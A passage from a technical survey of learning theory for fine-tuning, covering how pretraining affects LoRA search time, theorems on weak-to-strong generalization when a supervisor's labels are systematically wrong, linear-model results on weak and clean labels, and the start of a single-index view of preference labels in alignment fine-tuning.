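The search takes about 50 times longer at μ = 0.9 than at μ = 0.1. Near μ = 1, τ grows as 1/(1 − μ)².

Nwemadji and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with d = 1,000 and batches of 5,000 fresh examples. Learners with weaker pretraining began with a larger error but reached the target sooner. Two S-shaped activation functions showed the same pattern. With the activation function max(z, 0), the search became slightly shorter as μ rose to 0.2 and longer after that.

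For z³ − 3z, the search time also becomes infinite at one intermediate value of μ. Near the start, the pull on m is proportional to

μ(5μ⁴ − 4μ² − 2μ + 1),

which is zero at μ ≈ 0.32. At that value, the gain from agreeing better with the labels exactly cancels the effect of making the predictions more variable, much as in the trap with spiked inputs. In a simulation at μ = 0.325, the overlap was still only about 0.04 after 250,000 training rounds.

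Squaring the labels at the start of training removes this obstacle. In the same simulation, the learner left the plateau within 20,000 rounds and found the target after returning to the original labels. For the linear function, squaring also reverses the main result, so that stronger pretraining shortens the search. Like other label transformations, squaring doesn't help with preference labels.

The researchers also extended the theory to networks with several neurons and updates of higher rank. In the linear case, the rank does not affect the search time, but in their simulations with a quadratic activation function it did affect the final error. They report a related slowdown in small image classifiers.

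### Why both results can hold

In the warm-start theorems, the learner trains the pretrained direction itself, while LoRA freezes it and trains a separate update from scratch. In the linear model, if a learner could train μv directly, its error would fall as (1 − μ)²·e^(−2t), where t is the training time, so a learner with more pretraining would have lower error at every moment.

The required accuracy also matters. At μ = 0.9, the model starts with 1% of the original error, so it needs no labels to meet any target looser than that. The slowdown affects only the last 1%. In this model, μv points exactly along v but is too short, so a learner that could rescale its frozen weights would finish almost immediately. That makes the example look somewhat contrived, but Nwemadji and colleagues found the same slowdown when they added a random vector to the frozen weights.

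When d is large, the penalty is also smaller than the benefit, because the factor τ depends on μ but not d, while a warm start saves a power of d for k ≥ 3. In the LoRA model, the frozen weights themselves help with hard link functions by lowering the effective information exponent to at most 2. Except at special values of μ such as 0.32, the search time then grows only as log d, rather than as a power of d as it would without pretraining.

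The slowdown also depends on the loss function. With the correlation loss and a linear f, μ drops out of the average gradient, so pretraining does not change the speed of the search. The logistic loss for preference labels may behave more like squared error, because its gradients shrink as the predictions improve, but Nwemadji and colleagues did not analyse it.

Another kind of theory predicts the error after fine-tuning, but not how long fine-tuning takes. In *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) derived formulas for this error in a single attention layer, under stability conditions that they checked numerically. The layer learns a large shared component in pretraining, from a number of examples proportional to d², and then a rank-one change in fine-tuning, from a number proportional to d. Pretraining affects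 the fine-tuning formulas only through one noise term. Whatever pretraining failed to learn acts like extra noise in the fine-tuning labels, so better pretraining makes each label more informative.

Duranthon and colleagues also found cases where the test error is low even though the estimate of the new direction is poor. This can happen when fine-tuning reuses inputs from pretraining, because the network has memorized part of that data.

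Better pretraining can therefore lower LoRA's final error but make training slower to reach it. In a single pass over the data, slower training requires more labels, because every step needs a new one. With many epochs on a small dataset, it would mainly require more computing time.

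## What is proved when the supervisor is systematically wrong

If the supervisor makes no random errors but labels inputs using a direction u that lies 30 degrees from the target direction v, SGD converges to u instead of v, as in the earlier example of a tilted supervisor. Its overlap with v levels off at cos 30°, or 0.87, however many labels it gets. If the labels are yes-or-no, the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes on 30/180, or 17%, of inputs. Flipping 17% of the labels at random would only multiply the number of labels needed by 2.25.

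Real students sometimes do better than this. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2023 that large pretrained models fine-tuned on a smaller model's labels often became more accurate than the smaller model. The labels alone cannot explain this, because a perfect supervisor would give the same labels if the target were u, so the student must get some information about v from somewhere else.

### Stopping on the way to the supervisor

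One possible source is the starting point. With Gaussian inputs and small steps, SGD on average turns w along the shortest arc from there to u, and this arc can pass closer to v than u is. If the starting point and u lie on opposite sides of v, w may even pass through v. But if pretraining has given the student a stronger version of the supervisor's bias, w approaches u from the side away from v and never comes closer to v than 30 degrees.

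In between is the case where the student's initial error has nothing to do with the supervisor's, so that the two errors are perpendicular. Let a be the student's starting overlap with v, and b the supervisor's overlap with v. The highest overlap along the arc is then

√[(a² + b² − 2a²b²)/(1 − a²b²)].

For the supervisor at 30 degrees, where b = 0.87, this gives:

| Starting overlap a | Best overlap on the way | Angle from v | Wrong yes-or-no answers |
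| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 (random, d = 1,000) | 0.87 | 30° | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 29° | 16% |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 27° | 15% |
| 0.87 | 0.93 | 22° | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 16° | 9% |

The student's gain over the better of its starting point and its supervisor is largest when the two are about equally accurate. A student that starts at random gains essentially nothing. Training also has to stop at the right moment, and the loss on the supervisor's labels can't be used to find that moment because it keeps falling until the student reaches u.

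Restricting the search can permanently remove part of the error. Suppose pretraining has narrowed 1,000 dimensions down to a 30-dimensional subspace that contains v, and the student updates w only within it. SGD then converges to the direction of u's projection onto the subspace. If the supervisor's error points in a random direction, the projection keeps only about 17% of the error's length, and the final angle is about 6 degrees instead of 30. The restriction doesn't remove errors that lie inside the subspace. For example, pretrained models surely represent the length of an answer, so a supervisor's preference for long answers would probably remain.

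### A basin around the target

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Yao and colleagues, analyses a student that starts near the target. The starting point comes from PCA on unlabelled inputs, which have extra variance along one direction. The student is then trained with one-pass SGD on the supervisor's labels. The link function has an information exponent of at least 3.

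The main tool is an inequality that holds in a basin around v, which contains every w whose overlap with v is at least some constant τ. Let D be the distance between w and v, so that D² = 2 − 2m. Inside the basin, the average gradient step moves w towards v with a strength of at least

μD² − φD.

Here μ measures how steeply the loss curves around the target, and φ is the largest amount by which the supervisor's errors can change the average gradient. The pull toward the target is stronger than the supervisor's bias as long as the distance to the target, D, is greater than φ/μ. At smaller distances, the bias can be stronger.

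The theorem needs four conditions:

- The extra variance is large enough for PCA to detect.
- The direction of extra variance is close enough to v that the student starts inside the basin.
- The supervisor's bias is small, with φ/μ at most half the radius of the basin.
- The learning rate is small enough that noise does not push w out of the basin.

Yao and colleagues then prove that after T labels the expected squared distance from v is at most

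q·(2 − 2τ) + (1 − q)·(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²), where q = (1 − δμ/d)^T,

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. The learning rate is δ/d, and G measures the gradient noise. The first term starts at the edge of the basin and decays as labels arrive. The second is a floor. A smaller learning rate lowers the part of the floor that contains δ, at the price of slower decay, but neither more labels nor smaller steps can lower the part that comes from the supervisor's bias.

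### Does the student overtake its supervisor?

If u lies in the basin, the theorem's floor is at least twice the supervisor's squared error, so the theorem does not prove that the student ends up better than the supervisor. This follows from setting w equal to u. The average gradient is zero there, because a student at u already reproduces every label. The inequality then requires μD² − φD to be at most zero, where D is now the supervisor's own distance from v. So φ/μ is at least D, and the floor is at least 2D².

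For a supervisor 30 degrees from the target, D² is 0.27. Even if the basin were wide enough to satisfy the conditions, the bound could not guarantee an overlap above 0.73, which is below the supervisor's own overlap of 0.87.

If u lies outside the basin, the student beats the supervisor, but it was already closer to v before training. The theorem guarantees that it stays closer after training on the bad labels. This is useful because a student trained for long enough could lose its whole advantage over the supervisor. The theorem does not show, in either case, that a student can start farther from v than its supervisor and end up closer.

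The simulations come closer to showing this. Yao and colleagues used d = 200, the link function z³ − 3z and a supervisor with an overlap of only 0.5. In the first experiment, they varied the alignment between v and the direction PCA finds, from 0 to 1, and trained for 30 steps. The student beat the supervisor only when this alignment was above a threshold. Elsewhere the paper mentions success from an alignment of about 0.6, but a student that starts there is already ahead of the supervisor.

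The second experiment ran for 2,000 steps from several starting overlaps. The student that started at 0.1 never beat the supervisor. Those that started at 0.7 and 0.9 improved quickly, levelled off, and slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's error. The arc calculation predicts this rise and fall, but these two students also had a head start from their high initial overlap.

The most informative run comes from a test of learning rates. One student started at an alignment of 0.4, lower than the supervisor's, and finished with a higher alignment than the supervisor when the learning rate was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The arc formula gives a best overlap of 0.59 for this case, although it ignores the uneven variance of the inputs. With learning rates above about 10⁻², every student ended almost perpendicular to v, including those that started closely aligned with it.

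### How wide is the basin?

The proved basins are tiny, with radii of 0.6, 2.7 and 6.1 degrees for the three link functions Yao and colleagues examined. Only the smallest radius comes from a function with k = 3, as the theorem requires. That function is a hyperbolic tangent with its linear part removed. The other two functions have k = 2 and k = 1.

The constants are equally restrictive. With the paper's values for the hyperbolic tangent, the decaying term shrinks by a factor of e only after more than 300 million labels per dimension. The researchers present these figures as worst-case guarantees, meant to prove that the basin does not shrink as d grows. They are not useful for estimating how many labels a student needs.

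The paper contrasts the proved radii with an observed basin of about 50 degrees. That figure comes from an experiment in which the researchers fixed the student's alignment at 0.65, an angle of 49 degrees. They did not search for the angle at which training starts to fail. At the two higher levels of extra variance, the curvature μ exceeded the bias φ at that angle, which they take as the sign of a working basin. But at all three levels they tried, the measured pull towards v was smaller than the bias, for example 0.25 against 0.29. The run that started at an alignment of 0.4, or 66 degrees, is better evidence that the useful region is wide.

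The paper also calls pretraining essential, partly because a randomly started student fails even with correct labels. That result assumes a number of labels proportional to d, far below the d² or so that one-pass SGD needs for k = 3 on ordinary Gaussian inputs. With enough labels, such a student would leave the plateau, find u, and match the supervisor but not beat it. Pretraining would then still be needed to beat the supervisor, though not to match it. The paper reports a similar dependence on pretraining in checkpoints of real language models.

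### Learning one task without losing the others

A student can also be stronger than its supervisor because it has learned more. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Awano and Suzuki, studies this case. The true reward is a sum of several tasks, each with its own hidden direction. The supervisor is a small network that has learned only one of these tasks. The student is a larger network with a separate group of neurons for each task. Pretraining has narrowed the supervised task's target direction to an s-dimensional subspace but has not identified the direction itself.

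Training repeats the following steps:

1. The student generates an input, nearly always inside the subspace for the supervised task.
2. The supervisor gives the input a numerical score.
3. The algorithm limits the score to a narrow range around zero and replaces the result z with z·e^z.
4. The student takes one SGD step on the transformed score.

Since z·e^z = z + z² + …, the transformation adds the square of the score. For a link function such as He₄, this lowers the exponent from 4 to 2. Like other label transformations, it would not help with yes-or-no labels.

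Awano and Suzuki prove that about s^(3/2) labels are enough, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the dimension d. For s = 128, that is about 1,400. An exponent of 2 would normally require about s labels. The extra factor of √s comes from the rare inputs that fall outside the subspace. Each can move w far in the wrong direction, so the proof limits this error by using a learning rate of order s^(−3/2) instead of 1/s.

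The count covers only the labels the supervisor provides, not the correct labels needed to train it. By the paper's formula, that training takes about d²s correct labels for He₄, which is over 100 million at d = 1,024 and s = 128. A developer who already has the supervisor avoids collecting most of these labels, but one who has to build it first still needs them.

The supervisor's error limits the student's accuracy on the supervised task. The theorem's bound on 1 − m is no smaller than the largest of three quantities: the supervisor's misalignment, its average prediction error relative to the size of the reward, and the share of inputs outside the subspace. All three must be at most about 1/√s. At s = 128, constants aside, the supervisor therefore needs an overlap of at least 0.91, which the supervisor at 30 degrees does not reach. The theorem shows that the student can match a supervisor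 that is nearly right, but does not show that the student learns the task better than the supervisor.

The student's advantage comes from the other tasks, which the supervisor never learned. Awano and Suzuki prove that the neurons for these tasks keep most of their alignment if each task has more neurons than the supervised one, a smaller weight in the reward, or both. In their model, ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels can destroy that alignment. If an old task and the new one have similar directions, the old task's neurons may start with a larger overlap with the new direction than the neurons meant to learn it. The old task's neurons are then pulled more strongly toward the new direction and reach it first.

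A simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128 shows both effects. Its two tasks both used the link function He₄, and their directions had an overlap of 0.3.

| | Steps | Neurons for the supervised task | Neurons for the other task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor's transformed scores | 10,000 | Those with suitable signs and starts reach an overlap of about 0.95 | Keep an overlap of about 1.0 with their own direction |
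| Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels | 20 million | Have not converged | Reach an overlap of about 0.8 with the wrong direction |

Given the noise the researchers added to the supervisor, its neurons probably had overlaps of about 0.995, so the student finished slightly behind the supervisor on the supervised task.

The comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones, because the two methods also differ in their inputs and in how they transform the labels. Correct labels would presumably work at least as well if the student used them in the same way. The proof covers only the first layer of the network. It is still unknown whether the student's predictions on the other tasks stay accurate after the second layer is trained.

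The theorem applies only to even link functions, which give the same reward to z and −z. This excludes every reward that always increases with some quality, including the linear reward behind standard preference models. The theorem also assumes an information exponent above 2, which for an even function means at least 4. This excludes the simplest even reward, where raters prefer a moderate amount of something.

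### Learning hard features from correctly labelled examples

In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), Oh, Song and Yun found a way for a student to outperform its supervisor without pretraining. Each input contains noise and two signals that depend on the true label. Each signal is either easy or hard to learn, so an input can have two easy signals, two hard signals, or one of each. In a picture of a dog, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one.

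The supervisor is a linear network. Each hard signal appears sometimes with a plus sign and sometimes with a minus sign, and for a linear network the two cancel. The supervisor is therefore right on almost all inputs with an easy signal and exactly at chance on inputs with only hard signals. If 30% of inputs have only hard signals, its error rate is about 15%.

The student is a two-layer network that can use separate neurons for the two signs. It learns the hard signals from the mixed inputs, which the supervisor labels correctly because they also contain the easy signal. On the hard-only inputs, the supervisor's guesses follow the noise in each input. Its wrong labels do little harm at first because they don't consistently tie a hard signal to the wrong class. These errors look systematic because they depend on the input, but for the feature the student has to learn, they average out like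 random errors. A supervisor that was reliably wrong on the hard-only inputs would be a much harder case.

This explanation builds on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024), which found that adding mixed inputs hardly changes the supervisor but can greatly improve the student.

Oh and colleagues prove that the result depends on the number of labels n through the quantity

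n·p²·(strength of the hard signal)⁴/(d·σ⁴),

where p is here the share of mixed inputs and σ is the noise level. Above one constant, the student fits every label, including the wrong ones, and still has a low test error. Below another constant, it makes errors on at least 12% of the share of inputs that are hard-only, so it keeps a fixed fraction of the supervisor's error. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to d, and it quadruples if the share of mixed inputs halves. The proof assumes that mixed inputs outnumber hard-only ones by a large enough factor.

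With much more data, the student learns the signals before it memorises any noise. Early in training, it gives the true label for every training example, even those that the supervisor mislabelled, and its test error is close to zero. If training continues, the student eventually fits the wrong labels, as it does with random flips. Oh and colleagues observed the resulting decline in accuracy but did not prove it.

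The paper's simulation used d = 2,000 and a supervisor with 85% accuracy. With 75 labels, the student stayed close to the supervisor. With 2,000, it overtook the supervisor and stayed ahead until training ended. With 20,000, it was nearly perfect early on and then got worse. The quantity in the theorem is about 0.5 for 75 labels and 13.5 for 2,000, so the threshold would lie between those two values.

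An experiment also tested the idea on pairs of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell pairs of even digits from pairs of odd ones. The digits 4 to 9 were made very dark so that they served as the hard signals, and noise surrounded every digit.

| Supervisor's labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
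| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The gain rises and then shrinks, as the theory suggests. The evidence is fairly weak, because each figure is an average of only five runs and the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 percentage points between runs.

### Filling in what the supervisor leaves out

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a supervisor that misses part of the target. The correct label is the sum of an easy function (k = 1) of one direction and a hard function (k > 1) of a perpendicular direction. Their example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires vocabulary, which is easy but specific to the task, and logical reasoning, which is hard but useful everywhere.

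The supervisor starts with random weights and takes one gradient step on a number of correct labels proportional to d. It learns the easy direction but not the hard one. The student already has the hard direction in its weights from pretraining. Moniri and Hassani prove that one gradient step on the supervisor's labels gives the student a lasting overlap with the easy direction without erasing the hard one.

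The student then has both directions, while the supervisor has only one. The result concerns the first-layer weights after a single step, not test error. It also assumes that pretraining has found the hard direction exactly. The researchers warn that too much training on the supervisor's labels could make the student forget that direction.

Their other two results concern linear models trained with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. A supervisor with too small a penalty fits the noise in its own training labels. That noise was random in the supervisor's training data, but it becomes a systematic error for the student because it affects every label the supervisor produces. A student with a suitable penalty can remove some of this error.

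For independent label noise of variance σ² and n training labels in d dimensions, the supervisor's best penalty is σ²d/n, which is 0.25 in one of the simulations (d = 500, n = 2,000, σ² = 1). If the supervisor's penalty is at or above this value, a student with an ordinary ridge penalty can never beat the supervisor. If the supervisor's penalty is below it, a student with more labels than dimensions can always do better than the supervisor by using a small enough penalty. A student with fewer labels than dimensions needs a penalty within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works.

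Pretraining can overcome this limit. Moniri and Hassani also gave the student a lighter penalty along one direction learned in pretraining, so it could fit that direction more easily than the rest. If the direction is close enough to the target, the student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty. In their simulations, the student gained from better aligned directions, but a poorly aligned one gave no gain at any penalty.

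Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a limited supply of labels can play the same role as a penalty. In their setting, a linear student beats an equally capable supervisor only when the number of weak labels is neither too small nor too large.

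## What is proved in linear models about too many weak labels and a few clean ones

In linear models, theorists can calculate exactly when a student has too few weak labels and when it has too many. The features are fixed and training only sets a coefficient for each, so there is no search phase and the error starts to fall with the first labels. Random-feature networks, whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, behave the same way. The theorems apply most directly when a developer freezes a pretrained network and trains only its last layer.

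One mechanism explains most of the results. The student learns only part of the supervisor's error because it lacks the features, labels or training time to fit the rest.

### Errors the student's features cannot express

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal features. The correct label is x₁, but the supervisor gives 1.3x₁ + 0.4x₂, so its mean squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. A student whose only feature is x₁ fits these labels best with 1.3x₁. This keeps the supervisor's error in the x₁ coefficient but drops the x₂ term, so the student's error is 0.3² = 0.09. The mean squared difference between student and supervisor, called the misfit, is 0.4² = 0.16, which equals the student's improvement over the supervisor.

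Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the improvement is at least the misfit if the student can represent the correct answer and the set of functions it can learn is convex, meaning that the set contains every average of two of its members. Linear functions of fixed features form such a set. The student that fits the weak labels best is the point in this set nearest to the supervisor. Seen from that point, the supervisor and the correct answer are at least 90 degrees apart, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem. For a linear student the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the improvement equals the misfit.

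A student can be called stronger because it lacks a feature, since Charikar and colleagues define strength by the quality of a model's features rather than its size. In one of their simulations, pretraining data were so scarce that a two-layer network learned better features than an eight-layer one, which made the smaller network the stronger model.

The first condition matters a great deal. A student whose only feature is x₂ would fit 0.4x₂ to the same labels. Its misfit is 1.69, but its error is 1.16, far worse than the supervisor's 0.25. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the exact rule for a linear student with unlimited weak labels:

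improvement = (error that the student filters out) − A,

where A is the error the student would still have after training on unlimited correct labels. For this student that is 0.09 − 1 = −0.91. A large misfit can therefore mean that the student has filtered out mistakes or that it cannot represent the answer.

Charikar and colleagues trained a large pretrained model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, using labels from each of eight small supervisors in turn. The most accurate of the eight students was the one with the smallest difference between its supervisor's error and its misfit. But every student's error was larger than that difference, probably because none of the students could represent the answer exactly. Choosing a student this way also requires the supervisor's true error, which a developer can estimate only with correct labels.

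In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to classification with the cross-entropy loss. When the student's functions do not form a convex set, they proved a similar result for mixtures of several strong models, with an extra error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

### Why the number of weak labels has a best range

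If the student and supervisor have the same features, unlimited weak labels bring the misfit to zero, and the student does not improve on the supervisor. A shortage of labels can then act as the filter. Zeinalpour and Najafi worked out in September 2026 which numbers of labels help.

The supervisor fits its noisy labels exactly, and the student fits n of the supervisor's labels exactly. When several coefficient vectors fit equally well, each model takes the shortest. The student's vector is then the projection of the supervisor's vector onto the n-dimensional space spanned by the student's inputs. If n is at least the input dimension d, the student is a copy of the supervisor. If n is smaller, the projection discards d − n dimensions, which contain some of the supervisor's errors and some of what it got right.

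The student can gain only if the discarded part contains enough error to make up for the lost signal. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the projection shrinks signal and error in the same proportion, and the student gains nothing. Zeinalpour and Najafi therefore assume that the variance of the i-th direction is i^(−α). With α = 1.8, the tenth direction has 1.6% of the first one's variance. The student tends to keep more of the high-variance directions, but it loses part of every direction. With very few labels, that loss is usually too large for the student to gain.

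They simulated this with d = 400 and a supervisor trained on 200 noisy labels:

| Decay α | Variance of the noise in the supervisor's training labels | Numbers of weak labels for which the student wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | 0.5 | about 18 to 399 |
| 1.8 | 2 | any number below 400 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | about 39 to 399 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 or 2, and about 30 to 399 |

More noise widens the range because the supervisor has more error to remove. For α between 1 and 2 and low noise, the smallest useful number of labels scales as the noise variance to the power −1/(α − 1), so halving the variance at α = 1.8 multiplies the minimum by about 2.4. A faster decay raises the minimum. In the limit of large d, a number of labels equal to any fixed share of d is enough when α is at most 2, but for α between 2 and about 2.4 the share must exceed a threshold, which is about 8% in the third row.

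Having too many labels does little harm at the upper end of the range. The student's gain over its supervisor shrinks to zero as n approaches d, and for n ≥ d the student is exactly as good as the supervisor. Distillation experiments on language models have found that the student similarly loses its advantage when there are many labels.

The range changes when the student is wider. In a second model, Zeinalpour and Najafi give each learner its own set of random features, and the supervisor errs only because it has too few. Suppose that 20 of 400 input coordinates carry the signal, the supervisor has 16 features, and the student has 320. By their formulas, the student beats the supervisor with about 45 to 143 weak labels, does worse with about 143 to 648, and beats it again with any larger number.

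The loss in the middle is worst near 320 labels, where the student has just enough features to fit every label and its estimates become extremely unstable. With many more labels than features, the student can no longer reproduce the supervisor exactly. Its limited number of features is then the filter, and further labels only make its estimates more precise. If the student has far more than 400 features, the number of labels is again the filter, and the useful range runs from about 40 labels, twice the number of signal coordinates, to just under 400. In this second model, the student can beat its supervisor only if it has more features.

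### Stopping early

Limited training time filters errors too. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, studied a supervisor with few random features and a student with many more. The student starts at zero and trains on unlimited weak labels by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. After time t, it has learned a fraction

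1 − e^(−λt)

of the supervisor's component in each direction, where λ is the variance of the student's features in that direction. At t = 5, it has learned 99% of a component with λ = 1 but only 5% of one with λ = 0.01. If the answer lies mainly in high-variance directions and the supervisor's mistakes in low-variance ones, stopping at this point removes most of the mistakes. Training forever reproduces all of them.

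For networks with the activation max(z, 0), Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error can be as small as about the supervisor's error to the power 1.49. For linear networks, the power is 2. They also proved that no stopping time brings the student's error below three quarters of the square of the supervisor's. This limit still holds for a chain of students, each trained on the labels of the one before. A student that starts from pretrained weights might get below it, because the proof requires the student to start at zero.

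The limit is easiest to see when the answer lies in a single direction. Suppose errors are scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1, and the supervisor has an error of 0.1. If the supervisor makes the best use of its features, its predictions are uncorrelated with its errors, so they must consist of 0.9 times the correct answer plus an unrelated part with a mean square of 0.09. The total error is then 0.1² + 0.09 = 0.1. A student can filter out the unrelated part, but it still learns 0.9 times the answer, which leaves an error of 0.01.

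In October 2026, Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, showed that the activation max(z, 0) can reach the quadratic limit too. The result has several conditions:

- The inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere, and the target is a spherical harmonic of a single degree k₀. (Spherical harmonics play the role on a sphere that Hermite polynomials play for Gaussian inputs.)
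- The supervisor has more than about d^k₀ neurons, enough to learn the target.
- Training stops after the student has learned the target but before it starts to copy the supervisor's errors.
- The student is infinitely wide.
- Formulas derived for Gaussian features also hold for the actual network. The researchers assume this, and their simulations at d = 8, 16 and 28 agree closely.

For a target of degree 2 and a supervisor with d³ neurons, the supervisor's error is of order 1/d and the student's error is of order 1/d².

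Targets that mix several degrees can weaken the result, because the student learns them at different times. Suppose most of the target has degree 2 and a share of order 1/d has degree 4. A supervisor with d³ neurons cannot learn the small part, so no stopping time brings the student's error below the supervisor's by more than a constant factor. With d⁵ neurons and a degree-4 share of order d^(−5), the supervisor can learn both parts. But by the time the student has learned the small part, it has also copied some of the supervisor's errors about the large one. The student's lowest possible error is then the supervisor's error raised to the power 5/3. More generally, Oliveira and Paquette prove that if the supervisor can learn every part of the target, stopping anywhere in a certain window still gives an improvement that grows as a power of d.

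The quadratic limit applies to squared error, and classification can behave differently. Wu and Sahai analysed supervisors whose yes-or-no labels approach random guessing as the dimension grows. Depending on the setting, the student either classifies almost perfectly or does no better than chance. A student that learns only 0.1 times the right answer still gets the sign right if it has filtered out enough of everything else.

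### Equally accurate supervisors can have different value

Li and Cai proved in November 2026 that the most accurate supervisor can be the wrong choice, because the student's error depends on where the supervisor's errors lie as well as on their size.

In one example, the student can represent only one direction, and even correct labels would leave it with an error of 2. The supervision has an average squared error of 5, of which 4 lies in one direction and 1 in another. The student copies the part that lies along its own direction and filters out the rest, so it ends with an error of 2 + 1 = 3 if it copies the smaller part and 2 + 4 = 6 if it copies the larger.

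When a developer combines several supervisors, the usual accuracy-based weights can therefore perform arbitrarily worse than the best ones, counting only the error that better weights could remove. They give little weight to a supervisor that makes large errors, even if the student would filter out nearly all of those errors.

When training shrinks the labels, as early stopping does, a student may learn more from an inaccurate supervisor than from a perfect one. For example, if the correct answer is 1 and training halves every label, the student answers correctly when the supervisor answers 2, but answers 0.5 when the supervisor answers 1.

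### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Unlabelled inputs may not show which supervisor is better, however many there are. Li and Cai constructed two worlds in which the better supervisor is different, but a developer who collected every supervisor's answers, trained a student on each, and measured all the disagreements would observe the same results in both.

Let u, z and v be independent coin flips with values +1 and −1. The student can use u and z but not v. The first supervisor answers 2u + z + v and the second −2u + z − v. In world A the correct label is u/2 + v, and in world B it is −(u/2 + v). Working out the mean squared errors gives:

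| | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First supervisor | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained by the first supervisor | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Second supervisor | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained by the second supervisor | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Every student has a misfit of 1 in both worlds, but training on the first supervisor's labels increases the error by 1 in world A and reduces it by 3 in world B.

Mixing the labels helps because the two supervisors' errors partly cancel. The best mixture gives a weight of 5/8 to the better supervisor and 3/8 to the worse one, which gives the student an error of 2. If we don't know which world we are in, the safest choice is an equal mixture, which gives an error of 2.25. No amount of unlabelled data can improve on that in both worlds. But one exact correct label is enough to identify the world, because the correct labels in the two worlds always have opposite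 signs.

### How many clean labels the choice needs

In this theory, a clean label has no systematic error but can still contain random noise of variance σ². The number of clean labels needed depends on how many differences between candidate students remain unresolved. With five supervisors, four differences determine the best mixture, regardless of how many features the student has.

For Gaussian inputs and a target the student can represent, Li and Cai give the expected excess error after choosing weights for K supervisors from n clean labels as

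R + (σ² + R)(K − 1)/(n − K).

Here R is the error that remains with the best mixture. For K = 5, σ² = 1 and R = 0.1, about 500 clean labels bring the student within 0.01 of the best mixture, whether the student has a thousand features or a million. If the developer has exact equations for how the supervisors were trained, the supervisors' answers may already reveal some of the differences, and fewer clean labels are needed. Nobody has such equations for human raters or language models.

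The alternative is to train the student on the clean labels alone. Its average error is then at least sσ²/n, where the effective dimension s counts the directions in which the target varies noticeably compared with the noise. With s = 1,000 and the other numbers as before, the comparison is:

| Clean labels | Error with clean labels alone, at least | Error with five weak supervisors and clean labels |
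| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Weak supervision helps most when clean labels are scarce. Beyond about 10,000 clean labels, the mixture's own error limits performance. The theory does not cover the obvious compromise of also using the clean labels to correct the chosen student's remaining errors.

Deciding whether each student beats its supervisor is a separate problem from choosing weights. In simulations by Li and Cai, keeping the chance of any wrong decision at 10% took 175 clean labels for two unrelated comparisons and 749 labels for 256 unrelated comparisons. When the comparisons were duplicates, about 100 to 110 labels were enough, regardless of the number of comparisons.

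A random sample of clean labels can miss rare inputs. If one input in 10,000 is of a certain type, a random sample of 1,000 clean labels will include none of that type about 90% of the time. Supervisors that differ only on those inputs will then look equally good.

### What linearity rules out

The counts of clean labels rely on the fact that, for a linear student, training on a mixture of labels gives the same result as mixing students trained on each supervisor separately. This rules out interactions, such as one supervisor's labels helping the student find a feature that it then uses to learn from another's. Neural networks generally lack this property, and a linear student loses it too if the developer chooses a new stopping time or penalty for each set of labels.

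A linear student also cannot find a direction missing from its features, no matter how many labels it gets. In the single-index model, finding the hidden direction is the main difficulty and the cause of the plateau. The linear results therefore describe fine-tuning only if pretraining has supplied the right features. In the setting Oh and colleagues study, the student beats its supervisor by learning new features from weak labels. Nonlinear SGD can also gain or lose accuracy depending on where it starts.

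Most of these theorems also use squared error on numerical labels, whereas preference training uses a logistic loss on yes-or-no choices. The misfit result extends to classification, but Li and Cai leave losses other than squared error as an open question, so their counts of clean labels do not yet apply to preference data.

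## What the theorems predict for alignment fine-tuning

The theorems describe a learner that looks for a vector v using Gaussian inputs, whereas a developer fine-tunes a network on pairs of written answers. For any result to carry over, we need a reason to think that preference labels have the single-index form. Kallus (2025) proved in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that they do under fairly mild assumptions.

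### Preference labels as a single-index model

Developers usually want the fine-tuned model to earn a high reward without moving far from the base model, since a large move can damage its other abilities. Kallus writes this as a maximisation. The model should earn the highest average reward r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x, while its average divergence from the base model stays below a fixed limit. For the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best model π* is

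π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x),

where π₀ is the base model, the limit determines β, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β·h(x, y) + β·log Z(x), with h(x, y) = log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)).

Now suppose the chance that a rater prefers y₁ to y₀ is some increasing function of the difference between their rewards. The Z term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference. The factor β only stretches the function, which is unknown anyway. That leaves

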